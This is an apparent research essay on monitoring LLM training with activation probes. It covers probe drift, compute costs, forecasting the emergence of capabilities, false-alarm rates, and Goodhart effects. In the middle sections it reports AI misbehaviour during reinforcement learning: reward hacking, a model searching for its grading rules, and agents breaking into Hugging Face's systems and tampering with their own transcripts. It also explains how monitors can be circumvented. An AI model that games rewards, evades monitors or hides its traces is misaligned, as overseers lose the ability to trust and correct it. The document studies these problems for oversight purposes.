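The result for the text tokens calls for some caution because many of those probes scored at or near their maximum, which can hide a loss. On the short chat messages, though, most probes had room to fall, and no model lost more than 0.16. In four of the six model families, even a probe trained on the post-trained version did worse at the last token than one trained on the base version. Where developers had released a checkpoint from each stage, most of the change in the models' answers happened during supervised fine-tuning. These results suggest placing probes where the text mentions the object in question, such as at a file's name, and refitting them at the start of post-training.

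Refitting can't correct for changes in the test cases, which come from the agent's text during reinforcement learning. Suppose a probe detects whether a file has changed since the last test run, with 90% accuracy in short tasks and 60% in long ones. If short tasks make up 80% of the episodes at step 1,000, the overall accuracy is 84%. If the agent takes on longer tasks and short ones make up only 50% of the episodes by step 2,000, the overall accuracy falls to 75%, even though the probe's accuracy on each kind of task hasn't changed.

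To separate the two effects, a developer can run both checkpoints on both sets of episodes. The table shows an invented result.

| Checkpoint reading the text | Episodes from step 1,000 | Episodes from step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 84% | 75% |
| Step 2,000 | 85% | 76% |

When both checkpoints are scored on both sets of episodes, the later one does one point better on each set. Scoring each checkpoint only on its own episodes gives 84% followed by 76%, a drop that comes entirely from the later episodes being harder. Scoring both checkpoints on both sets doubles the number of readings for the pair. Using a fixed set of old episodes requires fewer readings, but the set will gradually lack the situations that the newer agent gets into.

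### Predicting success during a run

*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed study of reusing probes during training. Its probes predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, whereas world-model probes read out the situation described in a text. The aim was to save time. Testing a checkpoint normally means waiting while it writes out thousands of answers, but a probe needs only the activations on the question.

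The label for each training question was the share of correct answers when a checkpoint attempted it several times (eight times during pretraining). The probe learned to predict this share by minimizing squared error. The questions came from six benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and programming. For AUROC, a question counted as positive if the model answered it correctly at least half the time. The table shows the averages for one checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B, taken after 800,000 steps.

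| Method of prediction | AUROC | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The model's loss on the question | 0.580 | 0.150 |
| Linear probes, averaged over layers | 0.581 | 0.142 |
| Small trainable additions to the model's weights | 0.676 | 0.134 |
| Small transformer probe | 0.789 | 0.105 |

The transformer probe has its own layers, and each takes in the model's activations at the corresponding layer:

Z_k = D_k(Z_{k−1} + W_k H_k).

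Here H_k contains the model's activations at layer k, W_k converts them to the probe's smaller width, D_k is one layer of the probe, and Z_k is its output. The probe converts the last token of the final Z into a predicted chance of success. Using only the first 16 of the model's 32 layers, the probe still reached 0.773. Such a flexible probe would be a poor test for a world model, but that doesn't matter when the only goal is to predict success.

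The transformer probe also lost little performance on later checkpoints. One trained at step 200,000 had an AUROC of 0.764 at that step and 0.751 at the last pretraining checkpoint, compared with 0.778 for a probe trained shortly before the end. The method that adds to the model's weights fell from 0.674 to 0.568 between the same two checkpoints. Liu and colleagues conclude that the relationship between activations and success is an invariant property of the architecture.

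Question difficulty may explain at least part of a probe's high AUROC across checkpoints. Some questions are hard for every checkpoint, and a probe that detects hard questions will rank them correctly throughout training without measuring anything that changes. AUROC compares questions at a single checkpoint, so it doesn't show whether the probe's score would change as the model got better or worse.

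Liu and colleagues tested this in the same study. They damaged the 800,000-step checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights, then compared the actual average score with the predicted one.

| Checkpoint | Actual score | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Less noise | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| More noise | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The probe got the direction right but registered less than a third of the larger drop. Its AUROC on the badly damaged model was still 0.76. Liu and colleagues regard the probe as a warning of substantial damage that uses little compute and can be run often, which seems fair. However, someone watching for a new capability needs the level to be right, and a probe that understates a large drop this much might also understate a large gain.

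Results for a second model, Apertus-8B, were similar. The squared error of a probe frozen at step 400,000 rose from 0.080 to 0.138 by the end of pretraining, while its AUROC fell only from 0.78 to 0.74. A probe trained on the final checkpoint had an error of 0.109, so about half of the increase came from not retraining the probe, and the rest would have occurred even with a new one.

### When a frozen probe pays for itself

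Liu and colleagues write the total time for monitoring N checkpoints as

T = T_init + N · t_eval,

where T_init is the time to prepare the probe and t_eval is the time for each evaluation. The ordinary test needs no preparation but takes 0.78 hours per checkpoint. The probe takes 0.05 hours, after 5.9 hours to collect labels and 2.5 to train it. It therefore saves time from the twelfth checkpoint onwards. Their figures imply the following totals for 50 checkpoints.

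| Method | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 50 × 0.78 | 39 |
| Probe trained once | 8.4 + 50 × 0.05 | 11 |
| Probe retrained with new labels each time | 50 × (8.4 + 0.05) | 423 |

Retraining the probe at every checkpoint would take about eleven times as much compute as the test it replaces. A frozen probe saves more when the model writes long answers. For the reasoning version of OLMo 3, each probe evaluation was 232 times as fast as the ordinary test, but collecting the labels took 112 hours.

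A developer could instead use a shorter test, asking the model roughly 2% of the benchmark's questions in the same total time over 50 checkpoints. On the general-knowledge benchmark, the average score from such a sample was off by 3.2 points, compared with 1.6 for the probe.

World-model probes have an advantage here that success probes lack. The success labels describe one checkpoint and go out of date as the model improves, whereas the correct state of a board or a test suite in a fixed passage never changes. The developer pays for those labels once, and the formula becomes

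T = T_label + N · (t_read + t_fit),

with t_read for running the passages through the model and t_fit for training the probes. Refitting is then affordable, provided that the passages stay fixed.

### A worked estimate for a frontier run

An invented example shows the scale of the resources needed. Suppose a model has 1 trillion weights but, like many large models, uses only a fraction of them for any one token, in this case 100 billion. It has 100 layers, each with 16,384 activations per token, and trains on 30 trillion tokens. The developer saves 1,000 checkpoints and tracks 200 variables, with 2,000 labelled passages of 500 tokens for each variable.

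As a rule of thumb, running text through a model takes two arithmetic operations per token for each weight in use, and training takes six. The passages contain 200 × 2,000 × 500 = 200 million tokens, so running them through one checkpoint takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10⁸ = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Running the passages through all 1,000 checkpoints therefore adds about 0.2% to the compute used for training.

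Storage depends on how much the developer keeps. At 2 bytes per number, the quantities are as follows (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes).

| What the developer stores | One checkpoint | 1,000 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at every token and layer | 655 terabytes | 655 petabytes |
| Activations at one token per passage, every layer | 1.3 terabytes | 1.3 petabytes |
| The same at two chosen layers | 26 gigabytes | 26 terabytes |
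| The model's weights | 2 terabytes | 2 petabytes |

Keeping the weights is the most flexible choice, since a developer who keeps only the activations at one token can't probe another token later. But a developer who keeps a thousand copies of a frontier model's weights has to protect all of them from theft.

Fitting the probes adds almost no compute. One probe for each variable, layer and checkpoint makes 20 million probes. If fitting each probe takes 1,000 passes over its 2,000 examples, the total is about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a tenth of the compute needed to run the model on the passages at a single checkpoint.

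Agent episodes take much more compute than short passages. Suppose the developer replaces the passages with 20,000 episodes of 200,000 tokens each, generated anew at every checkpoint. That makes 4 billion tokens and 8 × 10²⁰ operations per checkpoint, which adds up to about 4% of training compute over the whole run. The rule of thumb also leaves out attention, the step in which each token draws on earlier ones. Attention adds little for a 500-token passage, but in a 200,000-token episode it takes about three times as many operations as the rest if every layer applies it to the entire text. That raises the total to about 19% of training compute. Models that handle long texts often use forms of attention that take fewer operations, so the true figure would probably be between 4% and 19%.

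### Published figures for recording and storage

Reports of low overhead for recording activations during training need careful reading. In *One Lens, Many Worlds*, Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026) describe WorldModelLens, software that attaches hooks to a network. A hook is code that can copy or change activations as the network computes them. They report about 12% overhead and conclude that continuous recording is practical inside training loops.

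But the 12% slowdown comes from hooks that do nothing. On I-JEPA, an image model and the only one measured, a step took 202.5 milliseconds without hooks and 227.4 with idle ones. Recording every activation took 1,360.4 milliseconds, 6.7 times as long as running without hooks. Challagundla and colleagues add that the figures are not final. The percentage may well be lower in a large language model, where each layer takes longer to compute. Still, a 12% slowdown would add more than five days to a 47-day run. Loading saved checkpoints on separate machines does not slow the training run.

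Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce Gemma Scope 2, a public set of interpretability tools for its Gemma 3 models. The tools include sparse autoencoders, the feature dictionaries that crosscoders extend to several checkpoints. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes training them on all layers and sub-layers of five models, the largest with 27 billion weights. Keeping every activation in the invented example would take six times as much space as Gemma Scope 2 did, for a single model and a few hundred million tokens of text.

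Dictionaries also take much more computation to train than probes. For the first Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% of the computation used to train Gemma 2 9B. A developer could not repeat that at every checkpoint.

### Which costs are hard to reduce

Computing on fixed passages is not a serious obstacle. If the run lasted 47 days, as the largest OLMo 3 model's did, its 1,000 checkpoints would arrive 68 minutes apart. With 64 processors that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, reading the passages would take 26 minutes per checkpoint, plus the time to load 2 terabytes of weights. Loading can take a large share of the time. Ravulapalli and Chadha, who ran all their experiments on one machine with eight processors, spent most of the time downloading weights.

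Labels take more work. The example needs 400,000 of them, and at two minutes each that is about 13,000 hours, or seven years of full-time work for one person. A simulator or a test suite can remove most of this work, but only for variables it can compute. Fresh agent episodes need new labels at each checkpoint. Checking 1% of the episodes by hand, at half an hour each, would take 100 hours per checkpoint and 100,000 hours for the run.

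Each agent needs its own simulated computer, so episodes take up machines as well as processors. If an episode lasts an hour, finishing 20,000 of them before the next checkpoint arrives requires about 18,000 simulated computers running at once. Each checkpoint would need nearly as many episodes as Silva, Tu and Monperrus used in their entire study of coding agents. A developer can avoid most of this extra computing by using the episodes that reinforcement learning generates anyway, but the test cases would then change with the model.

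Causal tests, which alter a representation and check whether the output changes accordingly, take much more computation than reading alone. If the developer tests each variable on 1,000 passages, with one real edit and 20 random ones for comparison, that alone takes about ten times as many operations as reading the passages. Trying ten combinations of layer and edit strength would bring the total over 1,000 checkpoints to 23% of the computation used for training. Running the same tests at 20 selected checkpoints would take about 0.5%.

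People's time may be the tightest limit. Measuring 200 variables at 1,000 checkpoints produces 200,000 scores. If 1% of them look unusual, someone has to explain 2,000 results, or about 43 a day, and explaining one properly can easily take an hour. For most variables, it makes sense to measure scores at every tenth or twentieth checkpoint and use saved weights to score the checkpoints in between if a score changes noticeably.

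### Anthropic's monitoring of training transcripts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview shows how one frontier developer has dealt with these demands. Anthropic monitored the model's activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning, for the first time on such a scale. It used one sparse autoencoder, trained on one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, from one post-training snapshot. The invented example, by contrast, reads 100 layers at 1,000 checkpoints.

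The team began with a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, awareness of being tested and reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting flaws in a task). An automated pipeline built contrasting pairs of texts for each concept and used them to find matching features in the autoencoder. The team also added features it had noticed while investigating individual transcripts.

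It then periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and recorded each feature's highest value in each one. If that value was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set, the system flagged the transcript. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and dropped those with an ordinary explanation, such as a model merely reading about deception. People reviewed only the most worrying clusters.

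In one case, the model searched the file system for its grading rules while a feature for strategic manipulation was active. In another, a fault in the training setup left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt over wrongdoing became active. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the system revealed, but never used the features directly as a training signal.

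This design avoids most of the steps that require heavy compute or labor. Training had already generated the episodes, the concepts needed no label for each transcript, and automated sorting reduced how much people had to read. But it is a method for finding individual transcripts, and Anthropic presents the results as case studies. The concepts also concern the model's conduct and attitudes, not the state of the files or machines it works on.

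The method would need several changes before the share of flagged transcripts could be tracked over training. An autoencoder trained on one snapshot may fit earlier and later versions of the model less well. The rule also depends on length, since a longer transcript gives a feature more chances to reach a high value. If different stretches of text behave independently, a transcript twice as long as those in the calibration set has about a 2% chance of being flagged instead of 1%, and one ten times as long has nearly a 10% chance. Agents often work for longer as they become more capable, so the share of flagged transcripts could rise steadily even if the model's conduct had not changed. Scoring excerpts of equal length would remove this effect, and rerunning a fixed set of old transcripts through each new snapshot would show how much the features had drifted.

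## Turning a probe curve into a warning

Once a developer has a probe score for every checkpoint, someone has to decide which changes in the curve justify a warning. They have to decide during the run, without seeing the rest of the curve or knowing when the capability will appear. A graph drawn after the run shows both, which makes it easy to pick a threshold that the probe crossed just before the capability appeared.

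### What a warning has to specify

Researchers who propose early signs of new capabilities seldom score them as forecasts. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) sets rules for doing so, which apply to probes as well as other signals.

The forecaster first defines the event in terms of behaviour, such as accuracy above 50% at three checkpoints in a row. Howe initially set the threshold at half of each run's highest score, but abandoned this after it failed twice. With that threshold, one odd checkpoint late in training can raise the highest score and so change when the event is recorded as happening.

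The forecaster then sets the alarm threshold using other runs and leaves it alone. Each run gets one alarm, and two numbers describe how well the rule works:

lead time = t_event − t_alarm

false-alarm rate = (runs with an alarm but no event) / (all runs with no event)

A forecast also needs an interval, such as "between 800 and 1,100 steps from now", and a record of how often events have fallen inside such intervals.

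Correlation between alarm times and acquisition times can't replace these numbers. Suppose three runs acquire a skill at steps 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000. An alarm that always sounds 1,000 steps early gives a perfect correlation, but so does one that always sounds 10 steps early, or even 10 steps late.

High detection accuracy doesn't guarantee lead time either. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, studied models that start giving harmful answers on many subjects after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as dangerous medical advice. Every 10 training steps, they measured how far the activations of four open models had moved along seven directions for traits such as honesty and power-seeking. They used a regression to predict the share of misaligned answers from these movements, and counted a checkpoint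 as dangerous if the true share exceeded 6%.

On datasets not used for calibration, the monitor separated dangerous from safe checkpoints with an AUROC of 0.989. But of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it gave early warning in only 4. In 16, the alarm came at the same checkpoint where the run became dangerous, and in 4 it came later, so the median lead time was zero. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor mainly as a lightweight way to decide when to run behavioural tests.

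### Induction heads and their precursor

Howe obtained a real lead time for induction, a skill that researchers understand unusually well. If "Okafor Street" appears in a text and "Okafor" appears again later, a language model can predict "Street" by copying from earlier in the text. This works even for names the model has never seen before.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads do this together. An attention head is a part of a layer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. A previous-token head, in an early layer, adds to each token's activations a record of the token before it, so the activations at "Street" show that it followed "Okafor". When "Okafor" appears again, an induction head in a later layer uses this record to locate "Street" and raises its probability as the next token. Because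 the induction head depends on the previous-token head's output, the previous-token head is a natural precursor.

Induction heads form within a short period early in training, and the model's ability to use context improves abruptly at the same time. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two settings predict the number of training tokens at which this happens:

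N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38,

where B is the number of text sequences per training step and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. Predicted and observed values correlated at 0.986, and the model's size made no significant difference. Doubling B delays induction until the model has seen about 1.5 times as many tokens. The formula gives the same answer for every run with the same settings, so it can't explain why one of them acquires induction before another.

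### Thirty small transformers

To study those differences, Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language that often repeated earlier passages. The runs differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices. The event was an advantage of at least 2 nats in predicting repeated text at two evaluations in a row. A 2-nat advantage makes the correct token about 7.4 times as probable. The alarm sounded when a previous-token head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10.

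| Alarm rule | Rank correlation with the event | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token score reaches 0.10 | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss crosses its best threshold | 0.977 | 50 steps |

The lead of 975 steps was about 15% of the training needed to reach the event. The loss rule ranked the runs equally well, but it mostly detected the event as it happened, and in at least one run it was 25 steps late, even though it had the advantage of a threshold Howe chose with hindsight. Rank correlation was the comparison planned in advance, and it alone would have shown a tie.

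Howe then used 15 of the runs to calibrate an interval and the other 15 to test it. The interval was 300 steps wide, centred about 975 steps after the alarm, and it contained the event in all 15 test runs. Since the events ranged from step 5,650 to step 7,400, the forecast was much more precise than a guess based on the typical run. The result is still compatible with a true success rate as low as 82%.

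### Runs in which the capability cannot form

Measuring a false-alarm rate requires runs in which the capability never develops, so Howe trained 15. Ten used the same language without repetition, which removed the reason to learn induction, and five used a single-layer model, which cannot implement the two-step mechanism. None of the 15 triggered the alarm. Howe had expected the runs without repetition to trigger it, but in this language the current token was enough to predict the next one, and the previous-token score never exceeded 0.061.

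The next experiment used a new language in which the next token also depended on the previous one, so the precursor, looking back one token, was useful even when the network could not learn induction. The alarm sounded in all 10 runs with induction blocked, between steps 650 and 4,400.

The repaired rule required both the previous-token score and a small early rise in copying behaviour at the same evaluation. The early rise alone gave transient false alarms in 2 of 10 runs. The combined rule gave none in the 10 blocked runs of either language. In the new language, it ranked 10 successful runs perfectly, with a median lead time of 1,900 steps.

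A world-model probe could fail in the same way as the original alarm. A model may come to represent whether a file has changed since the last test run because this helps it predict the next line of a log. A probe could then read that variable even if the model never becomes able to maintain a program. To find out how often this happens, a developer would need runs in which the variable is useful but the capability cannot form.

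### Blind tests of the rule

Howe then froze the original rule, published it, and applied it once to runs trained afterward. All 10 events fell within the predicted interval in a test with a wider network and less repetitive text, and 9 of 10 did in a test with a different artificial language. Neither test produced a false alarm, although each included only three blocked runs.

Further runs showed that the fixed delay of 975 steps was partly luck. Halving the learning rate (the size of each weight update) stretched the gap between alarm and event 2.27-fold, and halving the batch size stretched it 2.35-fold. A proportion held up better than a number of steps. In 80 runs across all conditions, the alarm came after a median of 84.3% of the time to the event, which gives

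t_event ≈ 1.19 × t_alarm, with a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times t_alarm.

This version passed its own blind test at a new learning rate, with all five events inside the range. The test was not very demanding, because the range is wide. For an alarm at step 5,400, the range runs from about step 5,990 to step 7,340, which is 4.5 times the width of the original interval. If the same proportions held in a frontier run, an alarm on day 20 would mean the capability should arrive between day 22 and day 27.

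Across the study, the combined rule gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 9%.

Howe had developed these standards on 466 runs of small networks that learn to generalise long after they have fitted their training examples. Several promising signals failed in that work. One monitor, tuned to give few false alarms, had a median lead of 10,400 steps under ordinary training but no useful lead once the training method changed. Another measure, which needed no labels, seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms in a confirmation test. It had mainly been detecting the experimenter's changes to training rather than the approaching capability.

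### From induction to frontier capabilities

The precursor also comes before induction in language models trained on ordinary text. Howe found this order in seven sets of public checkpoints from the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo 2 families. After 1 billion tokens, for example, OLMo 2 already had a previous-token score of 0.22 but no advantage on repeated text. But these releases can't be used to test forecasts for individual runs, because each provides only one run per configuration.

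Howe names several obstacles to using this work at the frontier. Most capabilities that worry developers have no known precursor. A laboratory with a single large run has no comparable runs in which the capability was blocked. Any change to the training method that alters the pace of learning requires recalibration. Nobody knows why the alarm comes after about 84% of the time to the event has passed, or whether the proportion would be the same for another capability. A capability can also fade after it appears, as induction partly did in the smallest Pythia model tested.

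To Howe, the lack of blocked runs looks like the easiest of these problems to solve. A developer can in principle remove the relevant training data at any scale, although doing so for a frontier model would mean paying for another run. The missing precursors are harder to find. Researchers already knew how induction works when they built the alarm for it, and it measures an attention pattern rather than a fact about the world.

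### RankMe and hard tasks

A more general signal would not require understanding each capability first. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, looked for such a signal in six transformers with 405,000 to 151 million weights. Each model learned eight tasks (copying, reversing, comparing, sorting, parity, addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication) at three levels of difficulty. Billa counted a task as acquired when the model reached at least 50% accuracy at three consecutive checkpoints.

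The main measure was RankMe, which estimates how many directions the activations effectively occupy. Billa ran 200 examples of a task through the network, put their final-layer activations in a matrix H, and computed its singular values σᵢ. These indicate how strongly the activations extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Then

RankMe(H) = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ.

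If two singular values are equal and the rest are zero, RankMe is 2. If their ratio is 3 to 1, RankMe is about 1.75, because one direction dominates.

In every network, RankMe fell sharply within the first 1,000 or so steps and then recovered. For modular arithmetic, it fell to about 2 at every model size. The networks acquired the easier tasks during or shortly after this collapse, but addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication usually took thousands of steps longer. The RankMe minimum came before acquisition in all 54 combinations of hard task, model size and seed, with three seeds per size.

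Billa also trained linear probes to predict the correct output from the final layer. The table compares their predictions with the 85-million-weight model's own answers at medium difficulty, at the last checkpoint before acquisition.

| Task | Complete answers correct (model) | Individual tokens correct (probe) |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing | 0% | 77% |
| Copying | 26% | 96% |
| Addition | 48% | 84% |
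| Modular arithmetic | 50% | 82% |
| Multiplication | 47% | 77% |

The probes may be less far ahead than they seem, because the two columns measure accuracy differently. The model gets credit only if every digit is right, while a probe gets credit for each correct digit. If its errors were independent, a probe with 84% accuracy per digit would get all three digits of a sum right only 59% of the time, not far above the model's 48%. The gap for reversing is too large for this to explain. The table also doesn't show when each probe became accurate, so we can't calculate lead time from it. For comparing numbers, probes already did well on random weights, so this is another variable that can be read from the start of training.

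RankMe's perfect record is weaker evidence than it appears. Its minimum came early for every task, so it was bound to precede any skill that took several thousand steps to learn. Billa classified tasks as hard if the networks learned them late and easy if they learned them early. Among the hard tasks, RankMe did not predict which a network would learn first. The collapse also occurred for multiplication in the smallest network, which never reached 50% on products of two-digit numbers.

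### The 49,000-step gap

The same problem affects the study's most striking number, a gap of about 49,000 steps in Pythia-2.8B between the geometric signal and the emergence of logical deduction, the ability to work out an order from several clues.

| Logical deduction | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe minimum | Step 32 | Step 32 |
| Accuracy | 0% up to step 10,000; 24% at step 50,000; 50% at step 143,000 | Peaked at 28% at step 100,000, then fell to 4% |

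The gap runs from about step 1,000, when RankMe had recovered, to step 50,000, when accuracy was 24%. With the 50% criterion Billa used for the small networks, the event would come at about step 143,000, the end of training, and the gap would be nearly three times as long.

An alarm based on the collapse and recovery would also have sounded for Pythia-410M, which never reliably acquired the ability. It would have sounded for all seven of the study's standard benchmarks too, since RankMe reached its minimum between steps 32 and 256 on each. Billa found the deduction task by screening seven additional benchmarks for one the model learned late, which nearly guaranteed a long gap. The 49,000-step gap therefore mostly reflects how slowly the model learned this one task. Billa acknowledges that the result needs confirmation on several hard capabilities and larger models.

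### Variation between seeds

Chance affects whether and when a model learns a capability, which complicates warnings based on even a good precursor. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds each. In one task, the model saw a string followed by the same string without its last token, and had to supply that token. At the smaller sizes, some seeds never learned to do this. At 160 and 410 million weights, all ten did, but at widely different training steps.

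The skill appeared abruptly when several attention heads acquired the right patterns. Copying the patterns of up to 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint into the previous checkpoint recovered most of the improvement. Baherwani and colleagues also found that, within one run, the model became able to solve different examples of the same task at different times. Averaging over many examples can therefore turn a series of jumps into a gradual rise, and the date of the event then depends on the examples chosen.

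*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading a single run can be. The researchers reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, with 80 different seeds, and continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the data, some models scored close to 0% because they did not answer in the required format, while the others scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. When the questions made up more than 20%, all 80 models learned the format.

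The chance of success can rise gradually with data or model size even though performance in any single run appears to jump. If a developer's alarm goes off and no jump follows, the warning rule may be bad, or that run may have failed by chance.

Broader measures vary much less. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) compared 50 training runs, ten at each of five sizes. Benchmark accuracy and probe scores for linguistic information followed similar courses across seeds, and the only two outliers were large models whose training loss suddenly spiked. This is encouraging for the reproducibility of probe curves, but a curve that looks the same in every run can't be used to predict which runs will acquire a skill and which will miss it by chance.

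### What a single large run cannot show

A developer with one frontier run gets one outcome for each capability. If the capability appears, the developer can't use the run to measure the false-alarm rate, and if it doesn't, the measured rate is either 0% or 100%. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%, the developer would need 59 runs without the capability and no alarms in any of them.

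Pooling results for many capabilities gives more data, but the results all come from the same weights and training text. A change in the learning rate could shift many representations at once and set off dozens of alarms. The developer also can't count the false alarms until the run is over.

Small proxy runs can fill part of this gap. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk et al., 2026) explains that cheap models allow repeated, controlled experiments, which can establish cause and effect at that size. Only experiments at larger scale can show whether a result carries over to a larger model. Proxies also can't help with an ability that appears only in larger models.

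Small runs are informative only if they are done well. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 34 million weights and tried to recover the usual smooth relationship between size and loss. They could not estimate it reliably with 16 or fewer combinations of training settings per size, and the estimate was accurate only with 256. They conclude that qualitative findings can carry over to larger models, but that numerical extrapolation compounds small errors. Performance on downstream tasks is harder to predict than loss, and *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports smooth, predictable improvement with scale on only 18 of 46 tasks.

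Alarm thresholds transfer poorly between models. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated a monitor on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then applied it to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, where it missed every dangerous checkpoint. Recalibrating it on the Qwen model's own data reduced the miss rate to 16%.

A developer can reasonably use proxies to learn whether a precursor comes first, what else triggers it, how much its timing varies, and whether the rule still holds when the training method changes. The threshold and false-alarm rate for the large run would remain rough estimates.

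### Most capabilities on the list will not arrive

Even a known and low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false warnings. Suppose a developer tracks 200 capabilities and 4 of them arrive during the run. The alarm detects 90% of those that arrive and sounds falsely for 5% of those that don't:

true warnings = 4 × 0.90 = 3.6

false warnings = 196 × 0.05 = 9.8

share of warnings that are right = 3.6 / (3.6 + 9.8) ≈ 27%.

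The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. The first row of the table uses 9%, the highest rate compatible with Howe's 33 blocked runs, which had no false alarms.

| False-alarm rate | False warnings | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 17.6 | 17% |
| 5% | 9.8 | 27% |
| 2% | 3.9 | 48% |
| 1% | 2.0 | 65% |

These rates apply to a whole run, and a developer who checks every checkpoint has many chances to raise a false alarm. With 1,000 checkpoints and independent errors, a 5% false-alarm rate per run allows only about one false alarm in 20,000 checks. Errors at neighbouring checkpoints are usually correlated, which makes the requirement less strict. Requiring a high score at several checkpoints in a row also reduces false alarms, but it shortens the lead time.

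Combining two signals can help more. If two alarms each had the rates in the original example and erred independently, requiring both to fire would give 3.2 true warnings and 0.5 false ones, so 87% of the warnings would be correct. Two probes on the same activations will rarely be that independent. Howe's combined rule paired an internal signal with a behavioural one, and these are more likely to fail in different situations.

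Whether 27% is good enough depends on what a warning triggers. Thirteen extra rounds of behavioural tests during a 47-day run would be manageable, and they might catch three or four capabilities early. Pausing the run 13 times, or imposing a legal duty to report every warning, would be much harder to justify.

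## When training pushes on the indicator

A developer who acts on a probe score starts to influence it. If the team drops a data mixture because the score rose too fast, or keeps the checkpoint with the most reassuring score, the probe helps determine which model they end up with. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem, now known as Goodhart's law, in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. He observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control.

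### Routes from training to the probe

Training can loosen the connection between a score and the real quantity in at least four ways.

| Route | Example | Intent required |
|---|---|---|
| The score enters the loss or the reward | Each episode loses reward in proportion to the probe's reading | Staff choose to train on the score |
| Staff make choices by the score | The team tries 20 data mixtures and keeps the one with the lowest reading | Staff look at the score, but need not want to distort it |
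| Flagged examples leave the training data or return in corrected form | A filter deletes every episode above a threshold | Staff choose the filter |
| Representations shift with no pressure on the probe | A frozen probe loses accuracy during fine-tuning on an unrelated task | None |

None of these routes requires the model to have a goal of its own. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls the result "circumvention". It avoids "obfuscation" because that word suggests an intent to conceal, which the training algorithm doesn't have.

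*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In the regressional kind, choosing a high score also means choosing favourable errors. In the extremal kind, optimisation leads to situations where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. In the causal kind, an intervention changes the measure without changing the goal, as when a teacher raises the marks instead of teaching the class. Only the adversarial kind involves a second agent, which has different goals and exploits the measure.

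The extremal kind of failure has already occurred in probes. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that simple probes, which averaged over a response or read only its last token, were very sensitive to length and became unreliable as responses grew longer during training. The researchers replaced them with a probe that learns which parts of a response to weigh most.

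The adversarial kind would require a model to have information about the monitoring and a reason to defeat it. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) mentions a case that comes close. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation, and some of them tried to tamper with their own transcripts, though these were text rather than activations.

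### The arithmetic of choosing by score

Suppose a developer trains 20 candidate models on different data mixtures and wants the one that is least able to attack computer networks. A probe gives each candidate a score S, which is the sum of the real quantity X and an independent error Z, both normally distributed. If the real quantity accounts for 60% of the variance in the score, then in units of the score's standard deviation Var(X) is 0.6 and Var(Z) is 0.4. With scores measured from the average candidate, the expected real quantity for a given score s is

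E[X | S = s] = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) = 0.6s.

The lowest of 20 independent normal draws lies about 1.87 standard deviations below the mean. The winning candidate's score is therefore about 1.87 units below average, but its real ability is only about 0.6 × 1.87 = 1.1 units below, and the remaining 0.75 is luck. Choosing this candidate did help, but taking its score at face value overstates the improvement by two-thirds.

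Trying more candidates makes the overstatement larger. With 200 candidates, the score improves by 2.75 units and the real quantity by 1.65, so the gap grows from 0.75 to 1.1. Neighbouring checkpoints of one run are similar, so 1,000 checkpoints give far fewer than 1,000 independent chances of a lucky score.

Selection also makes the score less informative. If many teams each picked the best of 20 candidates, the winners' scores would account for only about 29% of the variance in their real ability, down from 60% before selection, because those scores are all similar.

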